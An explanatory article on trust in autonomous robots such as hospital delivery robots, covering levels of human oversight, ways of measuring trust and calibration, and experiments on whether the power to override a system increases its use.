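# Trust in autonomous robots and how human oversight changes it

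## What do trust and human oversight mean for a robot that acts on its own?

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings, chooses its next action and carries it out without a person steering every movement. Such robots move goods through hospitals and warehouses, and driverless cars work the same way. Many still operate under human oversight, meaning that someone watches them, approves some of their actions or can stop them. Researchers who study trust ask when people will let such a machine act, whether people's confidence in it matches how well it works, and what difference the overseer makes. Since the 1980s, specialists in ergonomics have studied how far operators should trust automatic equipment, as Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) recount in *How Much Trust is Enough?*.

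Moxi, a hospital delivery robot built by Diligent Robotics in Austin, Texas, helps distinguish the terms. According to The Robot Report's *Five years of operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0* (2026), a new version began to reach hospitals in August 2026, after five years of operation in more than 25 of them. Moxi carries supplies, laboratory specimens and medicines, and the article cites the company's figure of 20 to 26 minutes for an average task.

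The following example involves a robot with similar duties, but its details are invented and do not describe Diligent's arrangements. A nurse puts a blood sample in the robot's drawer and sends the robot to the laboratory. A remote supervisor in an office across town watches its camera feed, along with those of several other robots, and can stop, reroute or drive it. A patient with a walking frame is coming down the corridor towards the robot, and nobody has told the patient anything about it.

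### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Many studies of robots use a definition from two engineers at the University of Iowa. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve ..." when the situation involves uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a machine or another person, as long as it acts on someone's behalf. Both conditions matter, because the nurse would have little need for trust if she knew the sample would arrive, or if she had a spare and no reason to hurry. In *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Rezaei Khavas (2021) compared several definitions and found the same two elements in each: the robot's actions may not serve the person's interest, and the person has something to lose.

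Trustworthiness is how well the robot performs and behaves, regardless of what anyone believes about it. Reliance is the observable behaviour of letting the robot act or following its advice. Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance using a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs feed an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour. Trustworthiness, trust and reliance can each change without the other two changing.

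Suppose a colleague tells the nurse that the robot once left a sample in a lift for an hour, and her trust in it drops. The robot still works as well as it did before, and she keeps using it because the ward's rules require her to send samples by robot.

Some weeks later, one of the robot's distance sensors begins to fail, and nobody has noticed yet. The robot is now less trustworthy, but her opinion of it and her habits have not changed.

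One night the laboratory needs a sample within five minutes. The robot takes twenty, so the nurse delivers it herself. She trusts the robot as much as before, and it works as well as before, but this time she doesn't rely on it. Lee and See list several reasons reliance can change without a change in trust, including a shortage of time, a heavy workload, and automation that takes more effort to use than it would save.

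Someone who judged the nurse's trust by counting her robot deliveries would miss the effect of the lunchtime story and wrongly conclude that she had lost trust on the urgent night. So it matters whether a study measures trust with a questionnaire or infers it from behavior.

### When trust fits the robot

Calibrated trust matches how trustworthy the system is at the task at hand. Overtrust exceeds that level, and undertrust (Lee and See write "distrust") falls short of it. Overtrust tends to produce misuse, where people rely on a system beyond its limits, and undertrust tends to produce disuse, where they reject help that would have benefited them. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step in after an automatic navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse comes from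 some paper mills, where operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the potential benefit.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how well a system works, so high trust is not a fault in itself. Beltrão and colleagues treat the top answer on their rating scale, "I trust it completely", as a sign of possible overtrust. That is a sensible warning sign for a technology with known weaknesses, but a rating alone can't establish overtrust. We also need to know how well the system works.

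Lee and See put the system's capability on the other axis and equate it with trustworthiness. This is somewhat narrow for a robot that works among patients. A robot that delivers every sample on time by cutting close past people with walking frames is very capable, but patients still have good reason not to trust it. Trustworthiness therefore has to include how the robot behaves towards the people around it as well as whether it finishes the job.

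Trust can also match a robot's capability on average but be wrong in particular cases. Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If the robot goes from excellent to poor and the nurse's trust barely changes, her trust has low resolution. They use "specificity" for how closely trust is tied to a particular function or time. A nurse whose trust has high functional specificity might trust the robot to cross an empty ward but doubt that it can use the lifts. If her trust also had high temporal specificity, she would trust the robot less at visiting time, when the corridors fill up.

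Lee and See name three kinds of information that support trust in a system. Performance is what the system does, such as the share of samples it delivers on time. Process is how it works, for instance whether it slows down near people because its software detects them or because it has reached a preset speed zone. Purpose is what its designers built it for, and whether the present job falls within that. Lee and See expect trust based on several of these to hold up better than trust based on only one, since a person who knows only the delivery record has no other reason to trust the system after a bad week.

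Robots raise complications that autopilots and factory controllers mostly don't. Rezaei Khavas points out in a review that robots move, so they can injure someone nearby; that they can work far away and get out of control; and that they come in unfamiliar shapes. Rezaei Khavas also distinguishes performance-based trust, which concerns a robot's reliability and competence at a task, from relation-based trust, which is the acceptance of a robot as a sincere and ethical social agent. The delivery robot mainly requires performance-based trust, although a patient who has to share a corridor with it may care more about whether it behaves considerately than whether it arrives on time.

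### What a person must do before the robot moves

Forms of oversight differ in what happens when the person does nothing. Suppose an empty bed blocks the corridor and the robot's software has planned a detour through a service lift.

With a human in the loop, the robot sends the supervisor a picture and a proposed route, and moves only after the supervisor approves. With a human on the loop, the robot sets off towards the lift without waiting for approval, while the supervisor watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody approves the detour or can prevent it, although someone may read about it in a log the next day.

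A supervisor who has gone to fetch coffee therefore does different damage in each arrangement. In the loop, the absence costs time, because the robot stands in front of the bed until someone answers. On the loop, it costs protection: the robot goes ahead, and the arrangement has turned into an out-of-the-loop one without anybody having decided that it should. (A supervisor in the loop who approves every request without looking at the picture gets to much the same place.)

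The same distinction applies in aviation. A paper by MITRE, an American research organisation, describes one mode in which the person must agree before the system acts, one in which the person can only veto, and a fully automated one in which the person does nothing. An older, more detailed scale by Sheridan and Verplank runs from manual work to full autonomy. PetroWiki gives a revised version with eight levels, which the table applies to the blocked corridor.

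| Level | Division of work | The delivery robot at the blocked corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything except the physical operation | The supervisor steers the robot around the bed |
| 2 | The person requests options and picks one | The supervisor calls up possible detours and picks one |
| 3 | The computer offers options | A list of detours appears without a request |
| 4 | The computer offers options and recommends one | The list marks the lift as the best route |
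| 5 | The computer selects an action and waits for approval | The robot stands still until the supervisor accepts the lift |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and proceeds unless the person objects | The robot heads for the lift, and the supervisor can cancel |
| 7 | The computer acts and then reports | The robot takes the lift, and the supervisor gets a notice |
| 8 | The computer acts alone | The robot takes the lift, and nobody hears of it |

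Level 5 is a human in the loop, where the robot acts only if a person approves. Level 6 is a human on the loop, where the robot acts unless the person stops it.

One robot can switch between these forms within minutes. Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, describe a robot arm on a mobile base that collects items from shelves. For some items, it starts by itself and the supervisor can interrupt. For others, it stops, requests help and waits for the supervisor to take over with a joystick. This kind of direct control from a distance is called teleoperation. In remote assistance, which some robotaxi services use, a distant person sends advice or instructions while the vehicle controls its movements.

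Monitoring means checking what the robot is doing, whether or not the supervisor then acts, while intervention means stopping the robot, correcting it or taking over. For example, the supervisor across town may monitor the robot all day and intervene twice.

### Four functions with separate degrees of automation

A single scale from manual to autonomous can't fully describe a robot, because some of its functions may be highly automated and others barely automated. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. A designer can set each function at a different level, from fully manual to fully automatic.

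The delivery robot at level 5, for example, gathers information through its cameras and distance sensors without human help. Its software analyses this information, labels the obstacle as a bed and estimates whether the bed will move. The software and the supervisor share the choice of route, since the software proposes one and the supervisor decides whether to accept it. The robot then drives itself. If the supervisor takes the joystick, a person handles selection and most of the implementation, while the robot continues to do the sensing.

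Human approval is limited because it covers the robot's decision but not the sensing and analysis behind it. A supervisor who authorises every detour still sees the corridor only through the robot's cameras and, often, through labels added by its software. If the software has missed the patient behind the bed, the supervisor may approve a bad route in good faith.

Parasuraman and colleagues proposed the scheme as a guide for deciding what to automate and how far. Their main test is how a given degree of automation affects the performance of the people who work with it. The reliability of the automation and the consequences of its errors are secondary tests. They put human performance first because they observed that automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it, and can give the operator new coordination tasks. The supervisor's job is an example, since nobody had to watch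 camera feeds when porters carried the samples.

### Supervisor, user and bystander

People around a robot differ in what they can see, what they can control and what they stand to lose. Robot designers were slow to account for these differences. In *Theory and Evaluation of Human Robot Interactions*, Scholtz (2003) observed that robotics experts had built most interfaces for other robotics experts, and set out to describe what information people need at different levels of interaction. Later surveys credit Scholtz with identifying five roles: supervisor, operator, mechanic, peer and bystander. Three of these roles are enough to discuss trust and oversight.

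The supervisor is responsible for watching the robot and intervening. In the hospital, this person has the most control and the most information about the robot's state, including the map, battery level, planned route and camera picture, but cannot see around corners that the cameras miss. The supervisor risks blame, extra work and perhaps losing their job, but is not in danger of being run over by the robot.

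The nurse is the user, the person the robot serves. She sees the robot when she loads it and may also see its arrival time on a screen. She chooses what goes in the drawer and where the robot takes it, but she controls very little after that. If the sample arrives late or warm, she has to draw blood again while her patient waits for a diagnosis.

The patient with the walking frame is a bystander, who neither uses nor supervises the robot. The patient sees it approaching but can't tell whether anyone is watching through it. The patient can only choose where to stand, and could end up with a broken hip.

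So the person with the most control has the least bodily risk, while the patient has the least control and the most risk. The usual definitions of trust don't fit all three people equally well. Wagner and colleagues' definition, which Rezaei Khavas quotes, describes a trustor who has put his or her own outcomes at risk. The nurse did that when she closed the drawer, but the hospital made that choice for the patient. Lee and See's definition fits the patient better, because the patient has a goal, getting down the corridor unhurt, and depends on the robot's conduct to achieve it.

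### Trust in the robot, in the supervisor or in the hospital

When the nurse says she trusts "it", she may mean the robot alone, the supervisor (whom she may never have met), the two working together, or the hospital and the company that run them.

The reliability of a robot and its supervisor together depends on how many of the robot's errors the supervisor catches, so trust in the pair is not a simple average of trust in each. Suppose the robot alone would go wrong on 4 trips in 100, and the supervisor catches 3 of those 4 errors. The pair then fails on 1 trip in 100. If a nurse's trust matches that record, it is calibrated to the pair but too high for the robot alone. On a night when the supervisor has twice as many robots to watch and catches only one error in four, the pair fails on 3 trips in 100. If the nurse's trust stays the same, it becomes overtrust, even though the robot has not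 changed.

Trust in an organisation also depends on different things from trust in the people who work there. Lee and See cite research finding that employees' trust in a boss depended on the boss's ability, integrity and benevolence, while their trust in the employer depended on whether they felt supported and justly treated. The research concerned bosses, not robot supervisors, so it applies here only by analogy. But it suggests that a hospital with an excellent supervisor on duty could still fail to win over staff who think management bought the robots to cut jobs. Beltrão and colleagues include a related belief in their questionnaire, "structural assurance", which is the belief that legal, contractual or physical mechanisms exist to make a technology safe to use. A patient who knows nothing about the robot or its supervisor may walk past it calmly, assuming that a hospital would not allow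 a dangerous machine in its corridors.

### Influence in both directions

Oversight can affect trust, possibly in several ways. A live camera feed reduces the supervisor's uncertainty, and a stop button lets the supervisor limit the harm from an error. The supervisor can also learn from each intervention, which may expose a fault or prove unnecessary. The nurse and the patient have no stop button, so oversight would have to affect their trust through their knowledge that someone else has one. Knowing this could reassure them or make them wonder why the robot needs watching.

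How to interpret any such effect depends partly on how trust is defined. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, whose account of trust between people was the most widely used when Lee and See wrote, define it as a willingness to be vulnerable "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control" the other party. On that view, a supervisor who feels at ease only with a finger on the stop button has not shown much trust in the robot, because the ease may come from the button. On Lee and See's definition, the supervisor's attitude toward the robot could have improved, but the button also makes the situation less risky and so a weaker test of trust. If people become more willing to let a robot act once they can override it, they may have come to trust it more, or the override may have reduced the trust they need.

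Trust can affect oversight in turn. Lee and See write that trust "supplants supervision" where direct observation is impractical, as it is for most of the day for the supervisor with several camera feeds. The supervisor pays more attention to robots that seem likely to fail and checks one with a good record less often. This is a reasonable use of limited attention as long as the robot still performs as its record suggests. But a supervisor who checks a robot less often also sees fewer of its errors, and so has less evidence to correct trust that has grown too high.

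## How can trust be measured when a person is able to step in?

A supervisor who lets a delivery robot carry on may trust the robot, or may be relying on the stop button. To find out which, researchers can ask people about their attitude, watch what they do, or record how their bodies respond. Most researchers ask, and *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires.

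A stop button makes answers to trust questionnaires harder to interpret, because a word like "system" may or may not include the person who holds the button. Some researchers try to settle this in their definition of trust. The Human-Robot Interaction Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) reports that one scale's definition, like that of Mayer and colleagues, sets aside any ability to monitor or intervene. But the database's compilers, who rate questionnaires against a quality checklist, judged that the scale's final items do not capture trust as the scale defines it. Respondents answer the items, so the definition can't settle whether they counted the person with the button as part of the system.

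### Questionnaires

The most widely used scale comes from Jian, Bisantz and Drury, who published it in 2000. People rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five are negative, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system", and seven are positive, such as "The system is dependable" and "I can trust the system". *It makes you think* (2025), a study of office work with AI, reproduces the wording.

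The statements are about the system in general and don't specify a task or the consequences of a failure. A nurse who would trust the robot with linen but not with blood has to give a single rating that covers both. One of the positive statements, "I am familiar with the system", doesn't seem to be about trust. A nurse who has watched the robot get stuck every day for a year could rate that statement 7, which would raise her trust score.

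Jian and colleagues treated distrust as the low end of trust, so many researchers reverse the negative ratings and average all 12. Scharowski and colleagues tested this assumption by showing 1,485 people in the United States two short videos each, one of an automated car and one of a chatbot. The AI worked well in one video and failed in the other, where the car did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian or the chatbot answered that 50 is bigger than 5,000. A model with a single trust dimension fitted the ratings poorly. Separating trust and distrust improved the fit, though one fit measure still missed the usual target. Trust and distrust scores had a correlation of −0.70, so people who trusted more usually distrusted less, but one score was not simply the reverse of the other.

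Suppose a supervisor rates every positive statement 6 and every negative statement 5, because she thinks the robot is good and stays wary of it anyway. Reversing and averaging gives her 4.75, which looks like a mildly good opinion with no particular worries. Separate scores would preserve the wariness, and that may be what keeps her looking at the camera feed. (Nobody in the video study could stop the car or correct the chatbot, so it can't show whether wariness has that effect.)

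Scharowski and colleagues also cite an estimate that more than half of publications change the wording of the questionnaires they borrow, and note that researchers rarely test the new version. When a robot is supervised, even replacing "the system" with "the robot" could exclude the supervisor from what people are rating.

The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust instead asks people about qualities that might make an agent worth trusting. Malle and Ullman (2023) describe how they built it in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*. They gave people 62 words or phrases and asked whether each was closer to trusting an agent to complete a task or to trusting it not to put them at risk. They expected two groups of words and found four: capable (for example "diligent"), reliable ("can count on"), ethical ("principled") and sincere ("genuine").

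The first version has four words for each quality. People rate how well each word describes the robot, or select "Does Not Fit". Without that option, a nurse who thought it made no sense to call a delivery robot "scrupulous" would still have to pick a number, which would count toward her average. A second version has 20 words and adds benevolence as a fifth quality. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists "considerate" among the words for benevolence, which is close to what the patient in the corridor needs from the robot.

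Rating different aspects of trust separately can reveal a change that a total score would hide. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), volunteers at the University of Southern Denmark interacted with a small humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. After the robot did something intended to break their trust, their ratings of its moral qualities fell clearly, while their ratings of its performance did not change significantly. However, technical problems left usable data from only 14 of the 24 participants, and the p-value for performance was 0.07, so trust in the robot's performance may have fallen too. Researchers have also used the scale with Pepper, another humanoid robot, to study how people respond to being told that a human is involved.

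People separate the qualities less sharply when they rate a particular robot than when they sort words. Malle and Ullman report that correlations between the subscales are often above 0.5 and that statistical analyses usually find only two groups, performance and morality. They also describe the scale as a measure of perceived trustworthiness, meaning the beliefs that contribute to trust. A patient could rate the robot capable and considerate and still not want to walk past it. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) objects that participants in the validation studies read sentences about a robot's behaviour, so the scale may work less reliably when people meet a real robot.

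The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American nonprofit research organisation. *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022) describes its nine statements. Four concern whether the person understands how the system should work, and five concern how well the person expects it to perform. The statements about understanding suit a supervisor, who can't judge when to step in without knowing what the robot can do. But a better understanding can call for less trust, as when a supervisor learns that a distance sensor is failing. Because the test covers only understanding and performance, it is also of little use to a bystander who wants to know whether the robot will behave considerately.

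A supervisor with several robots may have time to answer one question after every trip, but not to fill in 20 ratings. Malle and Ullman accept a single question, "Do you trust X to do Y?", when Y is specific enough. Asking whether she trusts the robot to get this sample to the laboratory by noon may therefore work better than a long questionnaire about the robot in general. Scharowski and colleagues are more sceptical because single questions are less suited to measuring complex attitudes, and researchers often don't use the same question in more than one study, which makes results hard to compare.

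Offering more answers does not necessarily make a single question more precise. Beltrão and colleagues asked people to choose from seven descriptions of trust, but in one of their two studies, scores on a longer questionnaire did not reliably differ between several neighbouring answers. They merged the seven answers into four.

### Behaviour and bodily signals

Researchers can also observe reliance directly. The table adds compliance (following the system's recommendation) and delegation (handing it all or part of a task) to monitoring and intervention. The examples in the table are invented.

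| Behaviour | What a researcher could record | What could change it while trust stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | How often the supervisor opens the robot's camera feed | Another robot needs attention |
| Intervention | How often the supervisor stops the robot or takes over | The robot meets more blocked corridors |
| Compliance | How often the supervisor accepts a proposed detour | The supervisor had already picked the same detour |
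| Delegation | Which trips the robot may make without approval | A new hospital rule requires approval for medicines |

A low number of interventions is an especially ambiguous measure of trust. The robot may have made no errors, the supervisor may have seen the errors and let them pass, or the supervisor may not have been looking. A researcher needs to know how many errors occurred and which of them appeared on the supervisor's screen. Compliance is easier to measure. The researcher can ask for the person's own answer before showing the system's, then count how often the person switches. This at least excludes cases where the two agreed from the start.

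Some researchers record eye movements, posture, heart rate or brain activity, which they can do without interrupting people's work to ask questions. But heart rate reflects stress and not necessarily trust, as Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) point out in *CRiDiT*. A supervisor's pulse may rise because the robot is approaching a patient or because her manager has walked in. Eye tracking is a more precise measure of monitoring because it shows where she is looking, but it doesn't show why she is looking there.

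### When a check is worth making

A supervisor can check one delivery and skip the next even if she trusts the robot equally on both. To see why, suppose she wants to minimize the staff time she expects each trip to take. Let *p* be her estimate of the chance that the trip fails, *d* the chance that a check catches the failure in time, *L* the minutes of staff time lost if the failure goes through, and *c* the minutes of staff time a check takes.

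If she doesn't check, her expected loss is *p* × *L*. If she checks, she pays *c* for certain and still loses *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* on average, from failures the check misses. Checking is cheaper when

*c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* < *p* × *L*,

which simplifies to

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a check takes 1 minute and catches 90% of failures. If a failed linen delivery wastes 30 minutes, checking saves time on average when the probability of failure, *p*, is above 1 ÷ (0.9 × 30), or 3.7%. If a failed delivery of medicines wastes 300 minutes, the threshold is 0.37%. A supervisor who believes that 2% of trips fail, whatever the cargo, will check the medicines but not the linen. A researcher who counted her checks might conclude that she trusts the robot with linen and distrusts it with medicines, although she thinks it is equally reliable with both.

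Supervisors who trust a robot to different degrees can also behave identically. If one believes that 0.5% of its trips fail and another believes that 3% do, they could both check every delivery of medicines and no delivery of linen. A researcher could not tell from the logs that the second supervisor expects six times as many failures.

The quality of the oversight also affects whether a supervisor checks the robot. If the camera picture gets so bad that a check catches only one failure in ten, the threshold for medicines rises to 3.3%, and the supervisor who believes the failure rate is 2% stops checking them. If the picture is fine but a busy shift makes each check take 6 minutes, the threshold is 2.2% and she stops too, although neither change has made her trust the robot more.

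Supervisors don't do this arithmetic before every trip. They also worry about blame, follow habits and rules, and sometimes check a robot to learn how good it is. All of these can change how much they check while their trust stays the same, which makes it even harder to infer trust from their behaviour.

A better experiment, based on the formula, would vary the loss to find the point at which a person starts to check. With the original values of *d* and *c*, a supervisor who skips the check when *L* is 50 minutes but makes it when *L* is 60 must believe that *p* is between about 1.9% and 2.2%. This measures her belief about the robot's reliability, which is one part of trust, provided that she decides as the formula assumes.

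Porter and Fealing varied the penalty for errors in an online task with 294 participants. Participants sorted pictures of full bullet cartridges and empty casings, and could use an automated system called Helper, which was right either 90% or 60% of the time. In the last phase, they decided for four pictures at a time whether to use Helper or sort the pictures themselves. The average share who chose to sort the pictures themselves closely tracked the penalty, and a logarithmic curve accounted for 78.3% of the variation. People's settled level of reliance did not correlate with their TOAST scores at the end, although the researchers had expected it to.

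The comparison puts the questionnaire at a slight disadvantage, because averages over many people vary less than individual choices and so are easier to predict. Participants also earned at most two dollars and lost points for wrong answers. The comparison is still a reason not to rely on a TOAST score to predict what a particular supervisor will do.

### Trust and delegation in the same trial

In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) asked people about trust and delegation together. Their 56 participants came from the Politecnico di Milano, where 45 studied computer science and engineering and the rest studied other kinds of engineering. Each participant watched seven videos of everyday actions, answered a question about the order of events, such as what happened after someone held a blanket, and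 then inspected an answer that the website attributed to an AI. Some of these answers came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, some were correct answers from the dataset, and some contained deliberate errors.

After each answer, participants rated their trust on a five-step meter from 0 to 4. They also said whether they would reject the AI's help with summarizing a similar video, use it and check the output independently, or delegate the job fully.

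Across 392 trials, participants chose to check in 58.7%, to reject the AI's help in 29.1% and to delegate fully in 12.2%. Chiatti and colleagues counted a trust rating of 3 or 4 as high. Participants kept control in 172 of the 217 high-trust trials (79.3%), choosing to check in 146 and rejecting the AI's help in 26. Even at the highest rating, they chose to check in 37 of 64 trials. High trust usually wasn't enough to make these participants delegate fully, though they seldom did so without it, with only three cases at low trust.

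Trust was still strongly related to what people chose. The researchers compared each rating with the same person's average, so that people who usually gave high ratings would not distort the result. When a person's trust was one point above their own average, the odds of choosing a more hands-off option were about 15 times as high (odds ratio 14.97, 95% confidence interval 7.14 to 31.37). For someone with a 10% chance of delegating fully, or odds of 1 to 9, multiplying the odds by 15 raises the chance to about 62%. The result doesn't establish that trust caused the choice, since an obviously correct answer could raise both.

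Willingness to delegate also grew during the session. With trust held constant, the odds of a more hands-off choice rose by a factor of 1.22 with each task, or roughly 3.3 from the first task to the seventh. Trust ratings showed no such trend, so someone who inferred trust from delegation would have reported an increase that the ratings don't show. Chiatti and colleagues treat the rise in delegation as exploratory, and can't say whether people were learning the task, getting used to the AI or getting tired.

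Some participants also saw an editable diagram of the events in the video. They were more willing to delegate, but the groups were small and the estimate was very uncertain. The diagram did not reliably bring delegation closer to trust.

The study's main limitation is that people only said what they would do and never actually delegated a task. Their choice had no effect on the next task, and nobody had to do the checking they promised. In the formula above, *c* was zero, and when checking takes no effort, even a tiny doubt justifies it. The 79.3% figure therefore probably overstates how often the same people would check in a day's work. The checking option also covers everything from a glance at one scene to redoing the whole task. Engineering students who are used to evaluating AI output may be keener to verify it than a nurse with a full ward, who would also be dealing with a machine that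 moves.

Chiatti and colleagues propose recording delegation as it happens, though they haven't yet tested the method. A log would show how much of a task the person handed over, what they then checked, and whether they took back control when something went wrong. For the delivery robot, it might show that the supervisor released a trip, opened the camera feed at the lift and took the joystick when a bed blocked the way. The researchers would still ask for occasional trust ratings, because the log wouldn't show why the supervisor opened the feed.

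### The gap between trust and trustworthiness

To judge calibration, researchers have to set these measures against the system's trustworthiness. Ding and colleagues express the comparison as a signed gap:

Δ = *H* − *M*

Ding and colleagues built a chatbot that calculates the gap between a person's trust and the system's trustworthiness while the person uses it. The gap is *H* minus *M*, where *H* is an estimate of the person's trust and *M* is an estimate of the system's trustworthiness, both between 0 and 1. A positive gap above a chosen threshold counts as overtrust, a negative gap beyond the threshold counts as undertrust, and anything in between counts as calibrated. For example, if *H* is 0.9, *M* is 0.7 and the threshold is 0.08, the gap of +0.2 indicates overtrust.

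The subtraction only makes sense if both numbers are in the same unit, and Ding and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established this for theirs. They rescaled questionnaire answers from 1–7 to 0–1, so a 6 becomes 0.83. For the chatbot's initial trustworthiness they used 0.925, its language model's score on MMLU, a general test of knowledge. A person who answered 6 to every question would start with a gap of −0.09 and count as undertrusting at every threshold they used. All 15 participants counted as undertrusting before they had exchanged any messages with the chatbot. But nothing in the questionnaire defines a 6 as "right 83% of the time". Some answers also counted in the wrong direction, so that more concern about privacy raised a person's estimated trust.

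Once the conversation began, about 85% of the weight in the estimate *H* came from whether the person accepted the chatbot's output, and the rest came from ratings. Acceptance is a form of reliance, so *H* would also change with the stakes and the effort needed to check the output.

Trustworthiness has no single natural measure either. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, had 418 people in the UK judge an AI's assessments of skin lesions, and compared their ratings with several measures of the AI's performance, including overall accuracy and the share of real melanomas it found. The choice of measure can change whether a person appears to trust too much or too little. If the delivery robot meets 100 obstacles, 10 of which are people, and its only errors are to mistake 5 of those people for objects, it is right 95% of the time but recognises only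 50% of the people. A patient whose trust is 0.7 then trusts the robot too little by the first measure (a gap of −0.25) and too much by the second (+0.2), and has good reason to care about the second.

Participants in that study also had trouble distinguishing between how much they trusted a prediction, how trustworthy it was, and how accurate it was likely to be. If a trust rating is mostly a guess about accuracy, comparing it with actual accuracy is more defensible, but the rating then has less to do with vulnerability, which the usual definition of trust requires.

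Asking for percentages seems to make trust ratings easier to compare with a robot's performance. On Schaefer's 40-item scale for robots, people estimate what percentage of the time the robot will be "dependable", "friendly" and so on (Human-Robot Interaction Scale Database, *Trust Perception Scale-HRI*, 2024). A researcher could compare the estimate for "dependable" with a delivery record, but no record shows how often a robot was friendly.

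Even when trust and reliability are measured in the same unit, a small gap between them can mean a large difference in risk. With a supervisor present, the delivery robot's failures fell from 4 trips in 100 to 1. If the supervisor goes home, the robot's reliability drops from 0.99 back to 0.96, and a nurse whose trust stays at 0.99 has a gap of only +0.03. All of Ding and colleagues' thresholds would class her as calibrated, although the robot now fails four times as often as she expects.

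Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller surveyed attempts to calibrate trust and found that the way researchers measured calibration often limited what they could conclude about whether an attempt had worked. Researchers can avoid having to measure trust and reliability in a common unit by making the robot less reliable partway through an experiment and seeing whether trust falls, while keeping the stakes and the time and effort needed to check the robot fixed. This shows whether trust follows the robot's performance, but not whether it was at the right level to begin with.

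## Does the power to override a system make people trust it more?

People are more willing to use an imperfect system if they can change what it does. The best-known evidence comes from forecasting, which involves no moving machinery or risk of injury. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) looked for a way to reduce people's tendency to reject a system's output even when it is at least as good as their own judgement. Earlier research had found this aversion especially strong after people saw an algorithm make a mistake, even if they had also seen it outperform humans. The three researchers suspected that people dislike being unable to step in when they think the algorithm is wrong.

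In their first experiment, 288 participants at a university laboratory estimated the percentile ranks of 20 real high school students on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. A statistical model could make the estimates for them. The researchers told everyone that the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average, and paid a bonus of up to $5 for accuracy. Before they began, participants in three of the four groups had to choose between the model and their own estimates for the whole task. One of these groups could not change the model's forecasts, and 32% of its members chose the model. In a group that could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and in a group that could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73% did. (The fourth group saw the model's forecasts and used them however it liked, so it had no choice to make.)

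A second experiment gave 1,040 people online a different task, ranking American states by their number of airline passengers. Of the people who couldn't change the model, 47% chose to use it, compared with about 76% of those who could.

The third experiment tested how much control people need. It used the maths test again, with 816 people online, and allowed adjustments of up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles. The shares who chose the model were 71%, 71% and 68%, compared with 47% of those who had no control. Even moving every forecast the full 2 percentiles in the right direction would only cut the model's error from 17.5 percentiles to about 15.5. People also didn't use all the control they had, and those with the 2-percentile limit moved the forecasts by 1.33 on average. Dietvorst and colleagues can't rule out that the amount of control had a slight effect, and an even tighter limit might have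 put more people off the model.

### Choosing the model and trusting it

Participants rated their confidence in the model after making their forecasts. In the first three experiments, these ratings were much the same with or without control, even though control had more than doubled the share of people who chose the model in the laboratory. The ratings came after the task, so they could have missed a difference that existed when people made their choice. But they also fit a simpler explanation, that control changed the options people were choosing between without changing their opinion of the model.

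A participant might believe that the model's forecasts are off by 17.5 percentiles, her own by 16, and the model's with her corrections by 14. She would then use her own forecasts if she couldn't correct the model and choose the model if she could, even though her opinion of the model would be the same in both cases.

The fourth experiment comes closer to showing a change in attitude. Online, 818 people made 10 forecasts, learned how accurate they had been, and then made 10 more. In the first round, some had to accept the model's forecasts, while others could adjust them, either by up to 10 percentiles or freely. Before learning how accurate they had been, people who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with their forecasting method than those who could not, but not significantly more confident in it. Afterwards, only those who could not adjust the forecasts became significantly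 less confident, although their forecasts had been slightly more accurate.

For people with control, these ratings covered their own adjustments as well as the model's forecasts, so they may have been excusing themselves as much as the model. At the end of the experiment, however, participants rated the model's forecasts and their own separately. Those who had started with control had more confidence in the model than in themselves, while those who had started without it had less.

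In the second round, everyone could also choose to use the model unchanged. Of the people who had been able to adjust it earlier, 30% used it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not. Because everyone had the same option, the difference can't come from some people having a more attractive one, as it could in the first experiment. But control itself may not be the cause. People without control saw the model's forecasts in the first round but made none of their own, so they had less chance to learn how difficult the task was. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that practice at forecasting may have given the others a higher opinion of the model.

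People who could adjust the model's forecasts did better overall because more of them used the model, but their adjustments often made its forecasts worse. Limiting the size of each adjustment kept the loss of accuracy small. The option to overrule 10 forecasts completely was just as popular, but in the airline experiment, people who had it were no more accurate than people with no control.

### Choosing the algorithm or seeing how it works

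Dietvorst's participants had what later researchers call outcome control, a say in what happens to the system's output. People can also have process control, a say in how the system is built. Nurses would have outcome control if they could change the delivery robot's route, and process control if they could choose which of two route-planning programs the hospital installed.

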